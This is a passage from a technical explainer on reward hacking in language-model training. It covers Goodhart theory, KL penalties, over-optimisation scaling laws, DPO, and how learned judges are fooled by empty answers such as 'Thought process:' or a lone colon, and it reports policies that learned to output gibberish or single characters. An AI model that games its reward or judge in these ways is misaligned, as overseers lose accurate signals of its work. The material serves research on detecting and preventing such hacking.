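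A proxy that differs from the true reward can be safe when the list of possible policies is finite. Suppose a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only one room is hackable, because cleaning just that room earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two, even though its true reward is lower. The theorem applies to language models because they can vary their probabilities continuously.

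The result is much less informative about how a run will go. It assumes a finite environment and makes no assumption about which policies training will reach. A tiny reversal counts as much as a large one. The definition also counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The result does rule out making a learned judge safe for unlimited optimisation without making it practically perfect.

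*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a developer needs to know. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the three-outcome example, the judge's scores correlate with correctness at 0.75 under the starting policy. The judge is hackable in this sense if it scores plausible errors at 0.72, because full optimisation then leaves no correct tables, but not if it scores them at 0.65.

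Low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation, a finding for which Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Regret is the gap in gold reward between the best possible policy and the one training produces. The judge that overrates a string of header tags is an extreme example. The string is worthless but scores 0.80. Because it appears only once in a million rollouts, it adds less than a millionth to the judge's average error, yet full optimisation without a penalty leads the policy to produce only that string.

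A small enough average error does limit the regret. If the average absolute error on the test outputs is ε and an output makes up a share d of them, the error on that output can't exceed ε/d. The regret is then at most twice the largest value of ε/d among the outputs the policy can write. This limit is useful only if ε is small compared with the share of the rarest of those outputs, and no realistic test set for free-form markup comes close to meeting that condition.

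High regret does not necessarily mean harm, however. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that comparisons with the best possible result cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a damaging one, and that comparisons with the worst possible result suit a malicious agent better than a misdirected one. The paper therefore uses what would happen if nobody deployed the system as its baseline. The baseline also matters in the three-outcome example, where only 21% of tables are correct at β = 0.01. That is far below the possible 100% but slightly above the 20% before training.

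### When a KL penalty does not contain the error

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the judge is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

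Suppose the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a million scores above 100. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average reward by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above 10,000 to one in 10,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.002 nats. If the starting policy's scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

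Further out in the tail, a given gain in proxy reward requires less KL divergence, so the proxy reward can become arbitrarily large while the divergence approaches zero. Since almost every output stays the same, the gold reward is no better than the starting policy's, provided that quality itself is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy is decisive. It separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The case Kwa and colleagues prove is closer to the weak form.

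The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also requires rewards with no practical upper limit, so a judge that scores tables from 0 to 1 can't produce the effect, though a reward model with unbounded scores might.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were roughly normal in two of the three samples and ambiguous in the third, where they fed random tokens to the larger model. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the starting policy was very unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that extreme scores were not a practical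 danger for that model, though a stronger search might have found worse sequences.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the gold reward grow without limit. The result can fail without independence, as one of their counterexamples shows. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge is exact for outputs whose quality is more than one unit from the mean, and for the rest its error is normal with variance 4. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. But outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32. Excellent outputs are so rare that mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber them among the highest scores.

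Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Dependence is also the more likely problem for a table judge with a bounded score. A developer should therefore worry more about whether the judge's mistakes are concentrated on particular kinds of bad table than about extreme scores.

### How much information a safe reward needs

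The strongest of these theoretical warnings is about agents far more capable than a table model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy reward that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the result of acting with no information and the worse result of maximising a reward unrelated to what people want.

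They derive a minimum for the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL( coin with chance s ‖ coin with chance v ).

Here s is the safety threshold, and v is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The quantity a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If s = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would be far too few, although a pretrained model may add information about people's preferences.

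The main assumption behind the bound is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group. They argue that the requirement is still enormous for an agent that maintains software for a power grid, because any given group of outcomes is unlikely to be reachable.

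Transcribing tables is different because the policy can write any markup it likes for a given picture, so a is 1 and the bound is only a few bits. Across millions of pictures, the bound becomes large only if judging one table teaches nothing about judging the next, which is clearly false. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect disaster from a table model, and considerably more reason for caution about agents that act in the world over long periods. It does not cover a reward that the designer keeps correcting during training, so such corrections remain a possible way to avoid disaster.

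Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, any amount of information about the true reward, however small, is enough for some proxy, optimised at some strength, to improve on the starting point. The theorem doesn't give that strength.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an estimate for a simple case in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain is at most

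σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 65,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 4.9, so a budget above 4.9 nats cannot raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. But p is hard to know for a real task, and independent rewards leave no room for a judge that misjudges a whole class of outputs in the same way. A developer who wants to know how much optimisation a particular judge can bear still has to find out by experiment.

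## Measuring how far a learned reward can be optimised

The most direct experiment is to train several policies against one judge, each further than the last, and ask people which outputs they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model under different KL penalties, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, human preference dropped increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually fell as the predicted reward rose.

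The policy furthest from its starting point was 250 nats away. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also contained "stubbornly", along with a stock phrase about a reasonable compromise offer. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts, so a check for the main topic alone might have passed them.

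In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best samples had an average predicted reward at about the 99th percentile of the human-written references, which roughly indicates where the decline began. For this judge at least, an average score that hardly any human-written summary reached was already a warning that further optimisation could reduce quality.

Optimising ROUGE, an exact metric, gave worse results than optimising a learned reward model. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then did the same with their reward models. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. An imperfect learned judge can therefore be optimised further than an exact metric that measures the wrong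 thing.

The judges also agreed with labellers less often as the policy improved. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with labellers about 70% of the time and ROUGE 57%. On pairs from the final trained policy, agreement fell to 62% for the reward model and 50%, or chance, for ROUGE. But the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so some of the reward model's decline probably comes from the pairs being harder to tell apart.

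### A reward model in place of people

Collecting human preferences for dozens of judges at many stages of training would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used their six-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered general instructions. They made 100,000 pairs of its answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

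Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy using either best-of-n or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing rollouts within a group. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

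With d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the average gold reward:

best-of-n: gold = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between judges and between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty, which was also written as β earlier. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the judge's errors overtake the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the independent noise from the previous section could not make the gold reward fall.

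Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. The formula still predicted the gold reward well when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10.0 nats, which took sixty times as many samples but added only about 4 nats.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues checked that a fit to the early part of a run extrapolates to the later part, but they had chosen the formula after seeing data from the whole range. The formula also can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

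The gold reward in these experiments is still a model's score, and one of their examples shows how much that matters. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the answers:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

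The proxy is clearly wrong about the tornado, and the gold model's score shows the error. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's correct answer. The experiments therefore measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and they miss any errors that both models make. Because both models came from the same family of language models, they may share many errors, and people might have noticed quality falling before the gold model's scores fell.

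### Where the gold reward peaks

The formulas give the best place to stop. For best-of-n, the derivative of d(α − βd) with respect to d is α − 2βd. It is zero at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative of d(α − β ln d) is α − β ln d − β. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gold reward there is β · d. Both second derivatives are negative, so both points are maxima.

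If a fit to a best-of-n experiment gives α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), which corresponds to drawing about 1,400 outputs. If a fit to a reinforcement-learning run gives α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 (d² ≈ 20 nats).

It is also possible to work out what a badly timed stop costs. If a run ends at c times the best d, the share of the best gain that remains is c(2 − c) for best-of-n and c(1 − ln c) for reinforcement learning. Neither share depends on α or β:

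| KL at the stop, relative to the best KL | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| one half | 91% | 95% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. The difference matters more than it appears from the table, because Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training for twice the best number of steps therefore takes a run to about four times the best KL, which under this formula loses almost two fifths of the peak gain.

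### What moves the peak

A policy could be optimised further against a larger judge before the gold reward started to fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. Because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in β allows much more optimisation before the peak. In the example above, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 2.2.

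More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and training on 2,000 comparisons only reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold reward. Collecting more labels is therefore a better first step than training for longer on a small set. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues say that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

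They also asked whether a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons can alone predict how far it can be optimised, regardless of the proxy's size and training data. They found only weak evidence that it can.

The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that a stronger policy is no better at finding a judge's errors. Gao and colleagues expected their laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the judge.

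The KL penalty, whatever its size, did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. A penalised run settled at some distance and had about the same gold reward there as an unpenalised run that had moved equally far, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO already limits how much each update can change the policy. If the result holds more generally, leaving out the penalty, as many recent recipes do, is not dangerous in itself as long as something else ends the run in time.

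Another way to move the peak is to collect fresh comparisons during the run and retrain the judge. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds with a new judge for each, adding up the rounds gives

gold = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k).

In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would add 2.5 to a gold reward of 1.8. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become short. The predicted gain is large enough to make retraining worth trying, but its size also casts doubt on the assumptions.

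### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on preference pairs directly. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It takes the solution of the KL-penalised objective from the previous section and rearranges it to express the reward through the policy:

reward = penalty coefficient · ln( new probability / starting probability ) + a constant for each input.

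DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to fit the labellers' choices. No separate judge scores rollouts, so these methods might seem immune to over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these algorithms also over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with other functions. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven penalty coefficients and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence increased, the share of model summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty performed best after only a quarter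 of the training data.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support a rise followed by a fall without favouring either formula. GPT-4 is also a learned judge, and each measurement used only 256 posts, which leaves a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

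Model size made a large difference here. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. In DPO one network is both the policy and the judge, so a smaller model is also a worse judge. The result therefore agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they varied the size of the proxy, despite the apparent conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

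The decline occurs because preference pairs leave too much undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers to one prompt, where one labeller preferred the first to the second and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy favours these two answers equally. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always writes the third answer, which no labeller has seen. A reward model has the same freedom, but its mistakes do harm only if later policy training exploits them, whereas in DPO a mistake changes the policy immediately. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair, it moved much of its probability to sequences that were not in the data.

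Within each model size, the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, did not predict how often GPT-4 preferred the summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How the achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues described the effect of judge size with smooth curves, but found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. The gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL budget. The previous section gave the exact ceiling, σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling is the lower of two limits, one set by the KL budget and the other by the amount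 of data.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. The starting policy chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed around the mean with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality says that, for any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Take f to be t times the reward's excess over the mean, for some positive number t. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is then t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

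gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). At a fixed σ, quadrupling the KL budget doubles this bound.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward response among the compared ones that are relevant to the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. To bound the expected maximum, Aouad and colleagues replace the exponential of the maximum with the sum of all the exponentials, which can only be larger. That gives

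gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best t now gives σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)). Neither half of the proof depends on how anyone turns the comparisons into a judge, so no cleverer reward model can exceed the limit within this simple setting.

If every response is relevant to every prompt, p = 1. With 3,000 comparisons, the logarithm is then 8.7 and the ceiling is 4.17σ. With 300,000, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is 5.16σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 24%. The increase depends heavily on p, though. If p = 0.001, the same extra data raises the ceiling by 81%, from 1.97σ to 3.58σ. For a table judge, p is best understood as how much comparisons on one picture help the judge score another. More labels therefore raise the ceiling by a much larger percentage if the pictures have little in common.

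The two limits also suggest increasing the KL budget in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one can't raise the limit on the gain and leaves more room to exploit the judge's errors. This rule is only approximate. Aouad and colleagues prove that comparing every pair within a small set of responses can achieve a gain close to √(2 · ln(p√(2M))) times σ when M is large. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, this logarithm is 6.7 instead of 13.3, so the largest budget the theory shows to be useful is about half the smallest it shows to be excessive.

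The theory doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proof, the judge's score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a score never lowers the gold reward on average. Past the budget, the gain would level off. Quality falls only if the judge scores some outputs higher than its own data support, as trained reward models do.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion as proxies. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of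 the labels.

The evidence that growth is very slow is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M only by adding prompts, so their results can't show whether 300 more comparisons on a familiar prompt are worth as much as 300 on a new one. They also didn't test the rule for the KL budget directly, since they fitted the height of the peak and not its position. Their largest n was 8,192, which corresponds to 8.0 nats.

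None of these experiments trained a policy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues used tilting, which reweights 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential of the judge's score. This imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Both methods can only choose among responses the starting policy has already written, so they would almost certainly miss the string of header tags from the previous section, which appears once in a million rollouts. Policy training can reach such outputs gradually, by first making similar ones more common.

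*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in full reinforcement learning, with a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions from outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and was lower after 600 steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. These results support the general shape of the curve for modern training, but not the particular dependence on the number of comparisons.

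### Why a KL budget does not carry over to another run

The same number of nats can mean very different amounts of optimisation, so taking the best KL from a published experiment is not enough. The best-of-n policies that Stiennon and colleagues list moved at most 5.2 nats from the start, while the two PPO policies they finally used moved 14 and 18, and people preferred the summaries from those two to the human-written ones. In their comparison of best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, labellers found them about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the start.

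Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning accumulates changes with each step. Some of these changes affect neither reward. Suppose a table has 40 bold cells and the starting policy chooses between `<b>` and `<strong>` at random for each. A policy that always writes `<strong>` is 40 · ln 2, or 27.7 nats, from the starting policy, and no reader would notice the difference. But if the starting policy rounds a figure in 10% of its rollouts, a policy that does so every time may be only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away.

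*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from a GRPO run on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 33% (from 42 to 28 correct out of 84), while the logged KL never exceeded 0.01. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the sample is small, but a comparison on 320 questions before and after training showed a loss of 43 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. Different units may explain part of the contrast with other experiments. Many GRPO programs log the average divergence per token, while Gao and colleagues give figures for whole responses, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. If this run logged KL per token, a value of 0.007 would come to about 2 nats for a 300-token answer.

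Proxy reward is somewhat better than KL for comparing optimisation methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer can therefore try best-of-n first, which needs no training, and record the judge's average score when the results of an independent check of the tables stop improving. It is reasonable to start inspecting a later training run closely when it reaches that score, though the run may produce errors that best-of-n never sampled.

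## Choosing a learned judge for text answers

When no rewriting rule can cover every correct form of an answer, a developer may let a learned judge compare the answer with the reference. This reduces false rejections, where a correct answer gets no credit, but increases false acceptances, where a wrong answer gets credit. If the reference for a table cell is `\frac{1}{2}` and the policy writes `0.5`, a string comparison rejects it. A language model will usually accept it, but may also accept `0.05` or a cell containing only a colon.

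*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rules can do much worse, though. In an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Learned judges can also be too strict. One reward model for mathematics rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

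### Why false acceptances grow during training

In a hypothetical example, 30% of a policy's answers are correct, 69.9% are ordinary mistakes and 0.1% are a trick, such as the word "Solution" with nothing after it. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary mistakes and every instance of the trick. In each round, the trainer discards the rejected answers and trains the policy to reproduce the mix that remains. Each category's share is therefore multiplied by its acceptance rate, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

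| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Trick | Share of wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 0.3% | 8% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 99% | 0% | 0.9% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 93% | 0% | 7% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 61% | 0% | 39% | 100% | 0.94 |
| 70 | 16% | 0% | 84% | 100% | 0.98 |

The judge's false-acceptance rate rises from 5% to 100% even though the judge never changes, because training removes every kind of mistake except the one the judge accepts. A rule that rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones would leave only correct answers after one round. Its false rejections would still do some harm, because the policy would drop any notation the rule rejects and would learn nothing from questions whose correct answers are always rejected.

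The trick wins in this example only because the judge accepts it more often than it accepts correct answers. If the judge accepted it half the time, the trick's share would fall to about one in 100,000 by round 10. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found much the same in real training runs on arithmetic, using a checker with planted errors, one of which made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that when this always worked, accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the error.

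*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple rule for errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

If J is positive, the policy learns, but more slowly when J is smaller. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In the invented example, J is 0.85 before training and −0.10 from round 10 onwards, so a developer who measured it only before training would have approved this judge.

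Random errors are much less dangerous, since a policy cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions, in which the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Even when errors are random, false acceptances seem to do slightly more harm than false rejections. In code-generation experiments with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

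### Rules and judges in mathematical reasoning

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rules and judges first on fixed answers and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect. These labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

When three popular rule-based checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. False rejections can therefore also increase during training if the policy improves enough.

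Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which the rule checks every answer and a language model rechecks only those the rule rejects. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter policy and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. The table gives results for the rule alone, for a hybrid with a general 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for a hybrid with the same model fine-tuned as a judge. The two middle columns cover only answers that the rule rejected.

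| Reward | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Share of correct answers accepted | Best benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rule, then general model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rule, then fine-tuned judge | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned judge did better than the general model on both measures of fixed answers but worse in training. At about step 450, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long gibberish. The general model was not hacked, and using it added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

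There is some evidence that fine-tuning makes judges easier to fool. When Huang and colleagues put misleading phrases in front of wrong answers, the fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of them and the original model 21.7%. However, they had also changed the prompt so that the fine-tuned judge saw the question as well as the two answers. This may have contributed to the difference, since other experiments, described below, found that showing a judge the question can greatly increase false acceptances.

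Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of their main types of deceptive answer, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run. They suggest that a deceptive answer can steer the reasoning of a judge that writes before deciding, and they recommend judges that don't. This explanation is plausible, but xVerify was also twice as large as the fine-tuned judge and had different training data, so one successful run is not enough to show that the direct verdict caused the improvement.

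### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across a similar failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, usually just an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and the judge was accepting them. The judge was a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, and it was given the correct answer.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten such answers on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance by a judge is a false positive.

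| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Empty answer in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:" and "Solution" |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution" |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:" |
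| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | colon |

A judge's worst case matters more than its average, because a policy can exploit a single answer that the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, looks fairly safe on average but accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 87% of the problems from one mathematics competition. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not a guide to current models.

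Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem because they used real attempted answers, very few of which consist of only a colon. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on these answers almost as well as the best judges did, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to resist such answers. They started with 160,000 graded answers from earlier work. For a random 20,000 of these, they had a model write a new answer to the same question, kept only its first sentence and labelled that as wrong. These sentences included none of the ten test answers, so the near-zero rates show that the resistance carries over to new phrases. The retrained judge also kept its agreement with human graders, at 0.90.

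The extra examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 answers alone, had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1% and the worst case to 11.5%. Fine-tuning therefore made this judge harder to fool, whereas it made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to fool. The content of the training data probably matters more than whether a developer fine-tunes the judge at all. Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against the new judge, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

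Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that Qwen2.5-72B received only the answer and the reference, reduced false acceptances from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. For general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Using a larger judge did not reliably reduce false acceptances either.

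A model's rate can change with the prompt and the problems. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B with nearly empty answers, using their own prompt and problems, and it accepted only 0.4% of the answers.

### A universal translation

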